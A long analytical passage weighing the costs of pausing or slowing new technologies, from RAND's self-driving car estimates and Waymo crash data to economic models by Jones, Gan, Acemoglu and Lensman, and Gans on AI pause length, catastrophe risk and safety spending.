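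But the deaths prevented and the rescues given up needn't fall by the same proportion. The trial tested novices, while most medical benefits come from trained scientists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions. If the model were a tenth as useful to attackers but fully useful to researchers, the restriction would prevent 100 deaths and give up 5,000 rescues. A professionally trained attacker would narrow that gap, but we can't tell from this trial by how much.

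### Waiting for nearly perfect cars

Self-driving cars allow a comparison between estimate and experience that medicine doesn't yet. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the think tank RAND, estimated the harm from waiting until self-driving cars were safer. Self-driving cars now operate in several American cities.

Kalra and Groves compared a policy that lets consumers buy self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that allow sales only when the cars are 75% or 90% safer. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), they explain that the model's user supplies the assumptions, including how fast the cars spread, how quickly they improve and how much they increase driving. The model calculates the deaths that follow from those assumptions but doesn't predict which assumptions are right.

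RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) reports that early release saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios tested, and over the short term in most. In one pair of scenarios, cars that go on sale in 2020 save 1.1 million American lives by 2070, while nearly perfect cars that go on sale in 2040 save 580,000. The difference is 520,000 lives, or an average of 26,000 for each year of waiting.

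The late cars in this example spread faster, reaching 80% of driving after 30 years instead of 40. They start 20 years late but reach that level only ten years late, in 2070 instead of 2060, so the pass-through for that milestone is 50%. They still save barely half as many lives as the earlier cars would.

Early release wins so consistently partly because of an assumption about learning. Kalra and Groves expected cars to get safer mainly by driving on public roads in large numbers, so keeping them off the roads would also keep them from improving. Waiting could match early release only if the cars improved quickly without wide use, which they thought implausible. Kalra also warned that a public backlash after an early crash could halt the industry and cost the most lives of all. Their report, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds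 of thousands” of lives* (2017), therefore suggests that a requirement somewhere in the middle may do best. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband ran a self-driving company and said that he had no influence on the study.)

### Crash data from 2025 and 2026

The outcome they thought implausible has partly happened. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, a safety group told The Verge Today, so Waymo's total is less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. Its fleet is also small. A May 2026 recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

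Even so, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. In RAND's early-release example, cars don't become 90% safer than human drivers until 2035, after 15 years on the market. Waymo's cars have improved sooner than those in the example but spread much more slowly.

These figures are Waymo's own, although NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that two independent analyses support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo raises its estimate of the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. A bigger limitation is that the comparison excludes freeways and covers only five metropolitan areas.

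It also can't measure deaths, which is what RAND counted. At a rate of about 37,000 road deaths a year, human drivers would cause only about three in 271 million miles. Even the serious-injury figure is based on only about three crashes, compared with the 58 that Waymo expected from human drivers.

The number of people protected so far is also small. Waymo counts 55 fewer serious crashes over its whole history, so taking its present fleet off the road for a year would probably cause dozens of serious crashes. RAND's figure of 26,000 lives a year would apply only if the pause also delayed a much larger future fleet.

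### Regulation or engineering?

American regulators never required the near-perfection that RAND warned against. The 2017 federal guidelines were voluntary, and California was preparing to allow tests without a driver as early as 2018. Fraade-Blanar notes in *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* that the traditional federal safety standards don't address automated driving systems. That gap may have discouraged some investment, but it didn't stop Waymo from opening services in several cities.

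The cars' failures look like engineering problems. In Austin, Texas, the school district recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its school buses. Waymo updated the software in late 2025, but most of the violations that federal investigators are now examining happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Its cars have also driven onto a flooded road and into active construction zones.

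California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 because of the construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide while it worked on a fix. It might not have done so without the ban, so delay caused by regulation is hard to separate completely from delay caused by the technology. Still, most of the wait since 2017 seems to have been the time it took to build cars that work, and a strict legal standard would have caused few extra deaths during that time.

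Until Waymo has a fix, the Californian ban delays little that the company could do safely, but that could change quickly. If the ban remains after the fix is ready, people will keep driving those freeways themselves until it is lifted.

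## A pause in frontier AI: counts of lives and dollars lost

A general pause in frontier AI (the most capable models) would delay every use of stronger systems, whereas the recalls and bans that slowed Waymo affected a few thousand cars. Most public estimates of the losses from a pause are short calculations by bloggers and forum writers, and most count deaths.

### Counting the deaths during a pause

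The simplest calculation starts from the roughly 150,000 people who die every day. Sufficiently advanced medicine could in principle prevent nearly all of these deaths, and AI systems doing the work of hundreds of millions of excellent researchers might develop it within years. On that assumption, a six-month pause would result in up to 27 million preventable deaths. Some people who make this argument still favor slowing AI down, because they think the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe is too high.

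A more detailed version weighs the deaths against the reduction in risk, assuming that a ten-year pause would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. About 63 million people die each year now, and the number should reach about 74 million by 2035, so the calculation uses 68 million a year. If AI medicine would have prevented all these deaths, the pause would result in 680 million avoidable deaths, or 8.3% of the 8.2 billion people alive. The lower risk would save only 82 million lives in expectation, or 1%.

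The arithmetic is right, but people who use it sometimes call the 8.3% a risk of dying from ageing, even though the 68 million deaths include those from accidents, violence and infections. The bigger problem is the assumption that medicine would prevent every death. The total would be lower if some causes of death proved incurable, or if trials would have delayed the cures anyway.

The first and third rows below use the published assumptions. The others change the medical gains, the cut in risk or the length of the pause.

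| Length of pause | Share of deaths AI would prevent | Chance of catastrophe | Lives lost by waiting | Lives saved by lower risk | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | All | 2% → 1% | 680 million | 82 million | −598 million |
| 10 years | Half | 2% → 1% | 340 million | 82 million | −258 million |
| 2 years | All | 2% → 1% | 136 million | 82 million | −54 million |
| 2 years | Half | 2% → 1% | 68 million | 82 million | +14 million |
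| 10 years | Half | 20% → 10% | 340 million | 820 million | +480 million |
| 5 years | All | 10% → 5% | 340 million | 410 million | +70 million |

Halving the medical gains is enough to justify the two-year pause, but not the ten-year one. To break even, a pause has to remove 0.83 percentage points of risk a year with the full gains (68 million divided by 8.2 billion), or 0.41 points with half of them.

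Another published version assumes 60 million deaths a year, a population of 8 billion and 40 years until AI matches human abilities. In this version, a ten-year pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. Deaths before the AI arrives rise from 2.4 billion to 3 billion, while expected deaths from catastrophe fall from 800 million to 400 million, a net loss of 200 million lives. The 40-year wait doesn't affect this result, because the deaths in those years occur with or without a pause. To break even, the pause would need to cut the risk by 7.5 percentage points instead of five.

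Counting deaths also leaves out how much life each person loses. Someone of 85 whom a new drug saves from cancer may live only a few more years, while a catastrophe would kill children as well. The two kinds of death are comparable only if AI medicine would greatly extend everyone's life. A count of deaths also gives no credit for postponing a catastrophe. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone and the pause only moves that date back ten years, people still gain about 8 billion years of life in expectation. That would make up for 680 million forgone rescues if each would have added less than 12 years. (A later section covers a formal model of when existing people should want superintelligence to arrive.)

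### The replies from supporters of a pause

Many supporters of a pause object that these sums leave out everyone who would live later. One of their calculations compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, by 2034 with waiting until 2100. The assumed chance of success is 50% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. Success in 2034 is valued at a trillion times the world's present yearly output, or about 10²⁶ dollars. Waiting 66 years reduces that value by 10²⁴ dollars, to account for the billions of people who die and suffer in the meantime.

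Waiting loses 10²⁴ dollars, which is only 1% of the total. The early version is worth 50% of the total, and the late version is worth 0.7 × 0.99, or about 69%. Failure would also lose a trillion future lives, but at a million dollars each, their value is too small to affect the answer. Waiting would still be better if it raised the chance of success by slightly more than half a percentage point over the whole 66 years.

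Critics reply that this calculation assumes civilisation is safe while it waits. If there were also a 0.5% yearly chance that a war, a pandemic or another disaster ended it for good, humanity would have about a 72% chance of reaching 2100, and the two options would be almost equal. Some critics also think that a future run by AI systems could have value even if humans lost control. That would make failure less bad and weaken the case for waiting.

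In another reply, supporters of a pause accept the value placed on present lives but dispute how much a pause would cut the risk. A ten-year pause that cut it by only one percentage point would not be worthwhile, but supporters say nobody is proposing that. They argue that a well-timed pause of five years or less could cut the risk by half or more, because it would come when the dangerous systems were close enough to study and would greatly increase the amount of safety work.

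At 68 million deaths a year, 4.1% of the population would die during a five-year pause. Even if AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a pause that halves the risk of AI killing everyone would save more lives in expectation if the risk started above 8.3%. If AI would have prevented only half of them, the threshold is about 4.1%. Two people who care only about those alive today can therefore disagree completely about a pause if one thinks it would halve a 20% risk and the other thinks it would hardly change a 2% risk.

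Some supporters accept a much worse trade-off for present people. One of them would delay AI by a year to avoid 0.1 points of risk, or as little as 0.002 points if the delay didn't expose the world to other dangers. Opponents answer that society spends far more on healthcare than on preventing extinction, which suggests that most people put more weight on their own and their families' lives. Spending is imperfect evidence for this, since people may also neglect a danger they don't believe in.

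A pause might also last longer than planned. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that there is a considerable chance society would end up with a lasting ban in practice. If a two-year pause had a 10% chance of lasting 50 years (an invented figure), its expected length would be 6.8 years, and the expected number of forgone rescues would more than triple.

### Putting the loss in dollars

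The economist Matt Clancy, whose estimate for a pause in science appeared earlier, has since calculated a dollar value for faster progress. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, he supposes that American income per person grows by 2.1% instead of 2% for one year, then returns to 2%. That extra growth is a twentieth of a year's progress, though people sometimes describe his result as the value of a full year.

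The extra 0.1% is worth $90 a year to each American. That comes to $765 billion across 340 million people over the 25 working years the average American has left. The boost also adds 0.005 years to life expectancy. Clancy values a year of life at $282,000, the low end of the US health department's range, which makes the health gain worth $479 billion. The total is about $1.2 trillion. His fuller model, which adds discounting and people not yet born, gives the same total.

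Clancy's post doesn't discuss AI, but Séb Krier, who writes on AI policy, applied it to the debate over a pause in a text that Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier* (2026) reprinted. He writes that talk of a pause makes him think of the value that would be lost, the people who would stay in poverty and the needless deaths from delayed medicine. He allows that some form of pause may be worth considering but wants a high standard of evidence for it. He doesn't estimate how much progress a pause would prevent, and without that estimate the $1.2 trillion can't be used as the cost of a pause.

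Dividing a dollar loss per person by the value of a life gives the reduction in the risk of death needed to break even. According to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Clancy's $1.2 trillion is about $3,700 per American, which would be justified by a reduction of 0.037 percentage points. If a one-year pause cost Americans twenty times as much, it would have to reduce the risk by about 0.73 percentage points. The loss would be that large if stronger AI would otherwise have doubled the rate of progress for the year.

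| Assumption about what a pause costs | Cut in risk needed per year of pause |
|---|---|
| AI medicine would prevent all deaths | 0.83 points |
| AI medicine would prevent half of all deaths | 0.41 points |
| Americans lose a full year's normal progress | 0.73 points |
| Americans lose a twentieth of a year's progress | 0.037 points |
| The 66-year wait, counting the whole future | 0.008 points |

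The results change greatly if future people are counted or if the assumed loss of progress is small. The three calculations that count only present people and assume large gains from AI agree to within a factor of about two. Their users disagree far more about how much risk a year's delay would remove. The ten-year pause in the first table removes 0.1 percentage points of risk a year, and the five-year pause that halves a 10% risk removes one point a year. In one scenario from economic models published in November 2026, described below, the first year removes 28 points.

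### Newer estimates of the cost

The most detailed recent dollar estimate is in *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) by Bayesian Investor, who wanted to protect his savings. He imagines an international agency that slows AI progress fivefold for two years from the start of 2028. In his median case, American shares immediately fall by 27.8%, and AI companies lose future revenue with a present value of $112 trillion.

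That total depends on very strong growth. Without a pause, AI revenue in the model grows from $930 billion in 2027 to about $200 trillion in 2040. Before discounting, the pause costs $543 trillion in revenue up to 2040, but less than $2 trillion of that is lost in 2028 and 2029. If the pause only delayed the growth path by two years, the loss would be about $342 trillion. The rest comes from the assumption that regulators would hold progress to half its unrestricted rate after the pause.

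The fall in share prices is a poor guide to the cost of each year of delay. Prices in the model fall 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year pause, presumably because investors mostly react to slower growth after the pause. Lost revenue is also a poor measure of lost welfare, because it leaves out what customers would have gained beyond the price they paid and doesn't subtract what the companies would have spent to earn it. The investor himself says he will probably support a pause by the time one is politically feasible.

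Good estimates of the welfare lost to a pause are still missing. In September, Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, said he hadn't seen a great analysis of the benefits lost per unit of time. He pointed out that during a pause in training, companies could still adapt existing models, build better software around them, run them more cheaply and reorganise their own work. A commenter on *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* predicts that if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, economic growth would still rise above 5% a year as people applied it to robotics and other fields. This is a guess, but if it is roughly right, a pause would delay much less than is assumed in the death counts.

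### What the 2026 proposals ask for

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures and the support of OpenAI and Anthropic, as Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to Fortune. The Decoder notes that it doesn't call for a stop or a pause.

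Granting the letter's request would therefore sacrifice very little benefit. Governments would pay for tools to monitor and enforce a slowdown, and could decide later whether to use them. Waiting to decide has some value because people will probably know more about the danger once more capable systems exist. Opponents who fear an indefinite ban could still object that the tools would make one easier to impose.

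Other proposals would slow development itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to pace AI, according to Axios. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), a group of state lawmakers urged AI companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately and to keep working together until safety progress has clearly overtaken capability progress. That condition has no end date, so the forgone benefits could be very large if safety research is slow.

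*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* summarises Dario Amodei's case that slower capability gains could allow a year or two for safety research and testing. If AI medicine would prevent every death, a delay of that length would lose 68 to 136 million lives. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% should accept one year of delay if it removes at least a twelfth of that risk, while someone who puts the risk at 2% should accept it only if it removes more than two-fifths.

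### Danger from using a model and danger from training the next one

The estimates so far simply assume a cut in risk. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how a slowdown might produce one. In his models, an AI company faces two kinds of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given ability in use, and it builds up every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far the company advances. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, writes the total hazard per month as

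λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Here F is the capability of the best model, h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge.

Suppose one stage of progress at full speed carries a 1% step hazard and a 1% state hazard. If the company takes twice as long, the step hazard stays at 1% because the company advances just as far, but the state hazard doubles to 2%. Without new safety knowledge, going slower raises the total from 2% to 3%. In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research at the usual level cuts all later hazards to about 36% of what they would have been. Doing that year of research first would cut the slow stage's hazard from 3% to about 1.1%, although the company would also face some state hazard during the year.

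The scenario covers the period from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outperforms the top human experts at nearly everything. Gan takes its main numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At full speed the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. He then compares several ways of setting the pace for three companies:

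| How the pace is set | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race for a commercial prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One rule for all, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Companies choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

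The common rule is the pace that would be best for the companies as a group, and it is nearly four times slower than the race. Companies go faster in the race because each gains from arriving early but counts only its own share of the danger it creates. If a single company slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals slow only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%.

Gan also tries a much lower chance of catastrophe at full speed, 25%, and a slow pace is still best. The common rule then cuts the risk to 3.8%, and by his formula the period lasts about 48 months.

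These results count the companies' own future value and leave out patients and customers. Adding patients would probably not change them much. If AI medicine would prevent every death, about 0.07% of the population would die during a month's wait. Under Gan's common rule, an extra month is justified only if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, because of his discount rate. Adding those deaths would raise the requirement to roughly 0.32 points, and the best pause length would still be between 55 and 69 months.

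The productivity of safety research has much more influence. Gan set its value to fit the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict safety rules could cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If safety research gave no protection, going slower would raise the danger at every speed. Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, so we can use the model to see what the answer depends on, but not to find the answer. The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the top experts, which many people would dispute.

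*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an earlier paper by Gan, estimates what customers would lose in a slowdown. A company could first put all its computing power into safety research, then follow its original development path after a delay. In the scenario, its stock of chips quadruples every year, so after a one-year wait it could follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and keep the rest for safety and customers. In the version with the smallest loss, the company spends 7.5 months on safety first, and customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years of AI services. In a more cautious version, designed for less productive safety research, they lose 13%, and an 8% chance of catastrophe remains.

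Customers bear most of this loss early. The cautious version gives up all the value of the first two years, which would be serious for someone who needs a treatment in that time. Gan doesn't convert the services into lives or compare them with the risk in a single unit. The paper also finds that a 12-month limit on delay may be too short. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy can meet that limit and also hold the risk to about 1% a month.

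A longer pause would need cooperation between rival countries, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long that cooperation could last. Each country's stock of chips keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly broke the agreement could advance. In Gan's example, a follower that starts six months behind would at first need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. After two years of the pause, it would need less than six months. Because the other side would have less time to respond, it would have to monitor more closely, and eventually the burden of monitoring would outweigh the benefits of the agreement.

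With his baseline numbers, that happens after 18.9 months. Joint safety research that both sides can verify extends the agreement to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These figures are only illustrative because they rest on assumed values for what each country gains. They suggest that a pause of a year or two might be feasible between rivals, but the five-year pause that some supporters want would need much cheaper monitoring or better terms than Gan assumes. The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040. By the simple death count, that pause would lose up to 340 million lives and would have to reduce risk by about four percentage points to offset those deaths.

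## Growth against extinction risk: Jones's model

Clancy's dollar estimate values a year of life at $282,000, whatever people earn. A fixed value stops making sense if AI makes everyone several times richer, because richer people gain less from an extra dollar and will pay more for an extra year of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones builds a model in which this value changes with income, and uses it to ask how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth. He wants to find out which assumptions determine whether people should shut AI down, and doesn't claim to know the answer.

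### When to switch the AI off

In the simplest version, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare can run an advanced AI for T years. Each year of running it raises consumption per person by a rate g, but also brings a chance δ that it kills everyone. When the planner switches the AI off, growth stops and the survivors keep the income they have reached. To keep the mathematics easy, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Expected welfare is then

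e^(−δT) × N × u(c₀e^(gT)) / ρ

Here e^(−δT) is the chance of survival, N is the number of people, c₀ is consumption today, ρ is the discount rate, and u(c) is the welfare a person gets each year from consuming c.

Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as

g > δ × v(c), where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u′(c) is the extra welfare from one more dollar, so v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value a year of life at about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is now about 6.

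The break-even risk is therefore g/6. If AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, the planner should run it only if the yearly risk of extinction is below about 1.7%. At 2% the planner never turns it on. At 1% the planner turns it on and waits until v has risen from 6 to 10. (Jones says that he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.)

### How fast extra income loses its value

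The time this takes depends on the curvature of utility, which is the economist's term for how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Jones measures it with a number, γ. Doubling a person's consumption divides the value of one more dollar by two if γ is 1, by four if γ is 2, and by eight if γ is 3. The case where γ is 1 is known as logarithmic utility. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1% a year, Jones gets these results:

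| Curvature (γ) | Consumption at switch-off, compared with today | Years of running the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 55 times | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are. The planner therefore accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity for a 55-fold rise in consumption, about the gap between the poorest countries and the United States today.

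If γ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling. With γ = 2, today's consumption set at 1, and Jones's value of life, yearly welfare at consumption c is 7 − 1/c. That is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles, 6.9 if it rises tenfold and 7 if it becomes infinite. Unlimited wealth can therefore add only 1 to today's welfare, while extinction would remove all 6. A planner choosing between today's income forever and infinite income immediately would accept an extinction risk of at most one in seven.

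Jones prefers a γ above 1. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing. Much of economics also uses values above 1. But nobody has observed how people value an income 55 times that of an average American, so the shape of the utility curve at that level is an assumption.

### When AI also prevents deaths

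In Jones's richer version, AI can also lengthen lives. The planner now either adopts AI permanently or never uses it, and the entire extinction risk comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. AI might raise growth to 10% or bring a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. It might also halve the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200.

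The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction at which adoption is still worthwhile. Jones doesn't report the second row, but it follows from his formula.

| What AI delivers | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Half the death rate, ordinary growth | 28.3% | 25.8% | 25.4% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
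| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, halving the death rate justifies about five times as much risk as raising growth to 10%, and far more than infinite wealth does. Extinction takes away years of life and medicine adds them, so Jones describes the two as "in the same units". Apart from discounting, a second century of life is worth as much as the first, whereas extra income adds less and less utility as people get richer.

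Jones doesn't calculate the losses from a temporary delay, but his equations can be used to do so. Suppose that γ is 2 and that adopting AI today carries a 2% risk of extinction. If AI would only raise growth, waiting a year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least about 0.16 percentage points. If AI would also halve the death rate, the threshold rises to about 0.62 points, nearly a third of the whole risk. Most of the difference comes from the 0.5% of the population whom AI would have saved during that year. The result is close to the 0.41 points from the simple death count in the previous section, which assumed that AI medicine prevented half of all deaths. It is higher because Jones's death rate is slightly above the real one and because he also counts the lost income.

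The death rate in this model halves on the day the planner adopts AI. If testing and manufacturing delayed the cures by 20 years, the acceptable risk with 10% growth would fall from 29% to about 23%, still well above the 4.9% for growth alone. People who expect AI to bring wealth but few cures therefore have much less reason to hurry than people who expect it to defeat ageing, even if both groups agree about the danger.

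### Why the discount rate can cancel out

The discount rate ρ doesn't appear in the simple break-even rule. The rule assumes that the loss of welfare from extinction and the gain from extra growth both start now and last forever, so discounting shrinks them by the same proportion. Planners who discount at 1% and at 5% therefore make the same choice. The rate mattered in Clancy's estimate because the danger began in 15 years and the benefits in 74.

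The discount rate matters again in the version of the model where ordinary growth compounds over time. Jones lowers the discount rate minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, this reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the planner now gives more weight to the loss of people in the distant future, who would have been rich even without AI.

But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. If welfare per person stays constant, the discounted future is worth about 2,000 years of today's population's welfare with AI and 182 without it. A 9% chance of the future with AI is therefore worth about as much as the certainty of the future without it.

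Much of that result comes from additional people, so anyone who doesn't count them can reject it. Jones answers with an example in which the same number of people are born each year with or without AI, and AI doubles their lifespans. Without discounting, the acceptable risk is then still very high, at 50%, and this figure is a better guide to the value of longer lives.

### The value of waiting for information

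Jones's planner knows how dangerous the AI is, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a planner who doesn't know at first but can learn by waiting. Their economy has many sectors, and each can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be harmful, which they call a disaster, some sectors that switched can go back, but others can't and continue to suffer the damage. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harm learning.

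Every year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that none is coming. In an illustrative example, the planner starts by putting the chance that a disaster is coming at 20%, and such a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the estimate falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. If a sector switches too early, there is a 50% chance that it can't go back.

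The best policy introduces the new technology in the least dangerous sectors first and extends it to the others as confidence grows. Reaching every sector takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster.

By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, a faster-improving technology reaches its first sector earlier, after about nine years instead of 18, but takes longer to reach the most dangerous ones. The wait is longer partly because damage in the model rises with the technology's power, so a sector stuck with a fast-improving technology suffers fast-growing damage. Rapid growth also puts more of the benefit far in the future, so a few years of delay lose a smaller share of it.

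The case for waiting rests on several conditions:

- **Some adoption is irreversible.** If every sector could always go back, the planner would use the new technology wherever it produced more than the old one.
- **Time alone brings the information.** The planner learns just as fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does.
- **The damage is large.** In the example it is between one and five times what the sector produces. If damage is smaller than output, a gradual rollout is still best, but faster growth then speeds it up.
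- **The discount rate is higher than the growth rate.** Otherwise total welfare is infinite and the planner has nothing to compare.

The last condition means that the model doesn't work for Jones's 10% growth at the example's 4% discount rate. In the model, the new technology also keeps improving while nobody uses it, so the result supports a delay in using AI but not a pause in developing it. A pause in development would also delay the improvement and so forgo more benefits.

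Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to let low-risk sectors decide when to adopt it and bar high-risk sectors from doing so until a set date. This resembles filters that block virology questions but allow ordinary medical ones. It works only if regulators know which uses are dangerous.

### When people learn only by using the technology

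In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans reaches the opposite result by changing where the information comes from. In his model, a planner can discover harm only by putting AI into use, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Rapid adoption can therefore be best even for a planner who expects AI to do more harm than good.

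Suppose that using AI for one period brings a benefit of 1, and that there is a 60% chance it also does damage of 2 (these numbers are invented). Using AI then loses 0.2 per period on average, so a planner who couldn't learn anything would not use it. But one period of full use reveals whether AI is safe. If it is, which has a 40% chance, the planner gains 1 in the next period. Otherwise the planner stops using it and loses nothing more. Ignoring discounting, the expected total over the two periods is −0.2 + 0.4 = +0.2, so the planner should adopt AI fully and at once.

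If adoption can't be reversed, full use loses 0.2 in both periods and the planner should not adopt. With the chance of harm at 52% instead of 60%, the best choice would be a trial at just under half scale. Irreversibility therefore makes Gans's optimistic planner more cautious, while a mildly pessimistic one may still start small to learn. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* similarly recommends small experiments over a pause because they can expose harms while people can still limit the damage.

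Self-driving cars are a good example of learning through use, since Kalra and Groves expected them to improve mainly by driving on public roads. Gans has ordinary harms in mind, such as job losses, misinformation and hacking. His argument doesn't apply to extinction, because people can't observe extinction and then withdraw the technology.

A planner also learns very little about a small risk by surviving it. Suppose the planner in Jones's model thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 2%. After ten years of running the AI without a catastrophe, the chance that the risk is 1% has risen only from 50% to about 52.5%. Yet running the AI is justified at 1% but not at 2%.

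For risks of this kind, useful evidence has to come from tests that don't expose the whole world, such as those the UK AI Security Institute ran on hacking models. Gans's model also supports this. When laboratory work can reveal the harm, the chance to learn never speeds up adoption and can slow irreversible adoption.

### Paying for safety instead of stopping

In Jones's first paper, the choice is between running the AI and stopping it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a draft from March 2025, he instead assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He begins with covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's economic output by cutting back their activities to avoid a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade is at least that high.

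In Jones's baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and a full year's national income would remove half of the removable part. The best policy in the draft is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations that Jones ran with different inputs, the best share of income to spend averaged 8.1%. It was zero in a third of them, where the risk was tiny or the spending didn't work well. These figures give no weight to future generations.

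Jones's baseline share of 15.8% of income is higher than his own inputs justify. Spending that much for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income, or $134,000 per American. That spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at his value of $10 million per life. The draft seems to compare the value of a life with one year of spending, although the spending lasts ten years.

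Correcting this has the same effect in his equations as dividing the risk by ten. After the correction, the 1% baseline risk justifies no spending, a 5% risk justifies about 8.3% of income a year, and a 10% risk justifies the original 15.8%. The draft cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Very large spending is therefore still right for anyone who accepts those estimates and Jones's guess about what the money can achieve.

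In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley likewise argue, without appealing to the distant future, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending to guard against catastrophes.

Unlike a pause, spending on safety research doesn't make patients wait for AI's benefits. But it can replace a pause only if lack of money is what limits that research. If researchers first need access to stronger systems or more time, a larger budget won't help much unless development also slows down.

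### One planner and one fixed risk

Jones's planner makes a single choice for everyone, but the value of a year of life depends on income. With γ = 2, a person who consumes half as much as the average American has a v of 2.5 and should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and should accept less than 0.8%. Jones sets v from American incomes. Most people in the world are poorer, so a planner for the whole world might accept more risk than his tables show. This assumes, as the model does, that the poor would share in the growth.

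The risk in his model also stays the same however long the planner waits. Jones acknowledges that safety research might lower it, and that the best choice may be to delay until no further reduction is possible. His cut-offs would apply only then. A risk above the cut-off is a reason not to use AI at its present level of safety, but a risk below the cut-off isn't enough to justify using it now. (The next section covers a model in which safety improves with time.)

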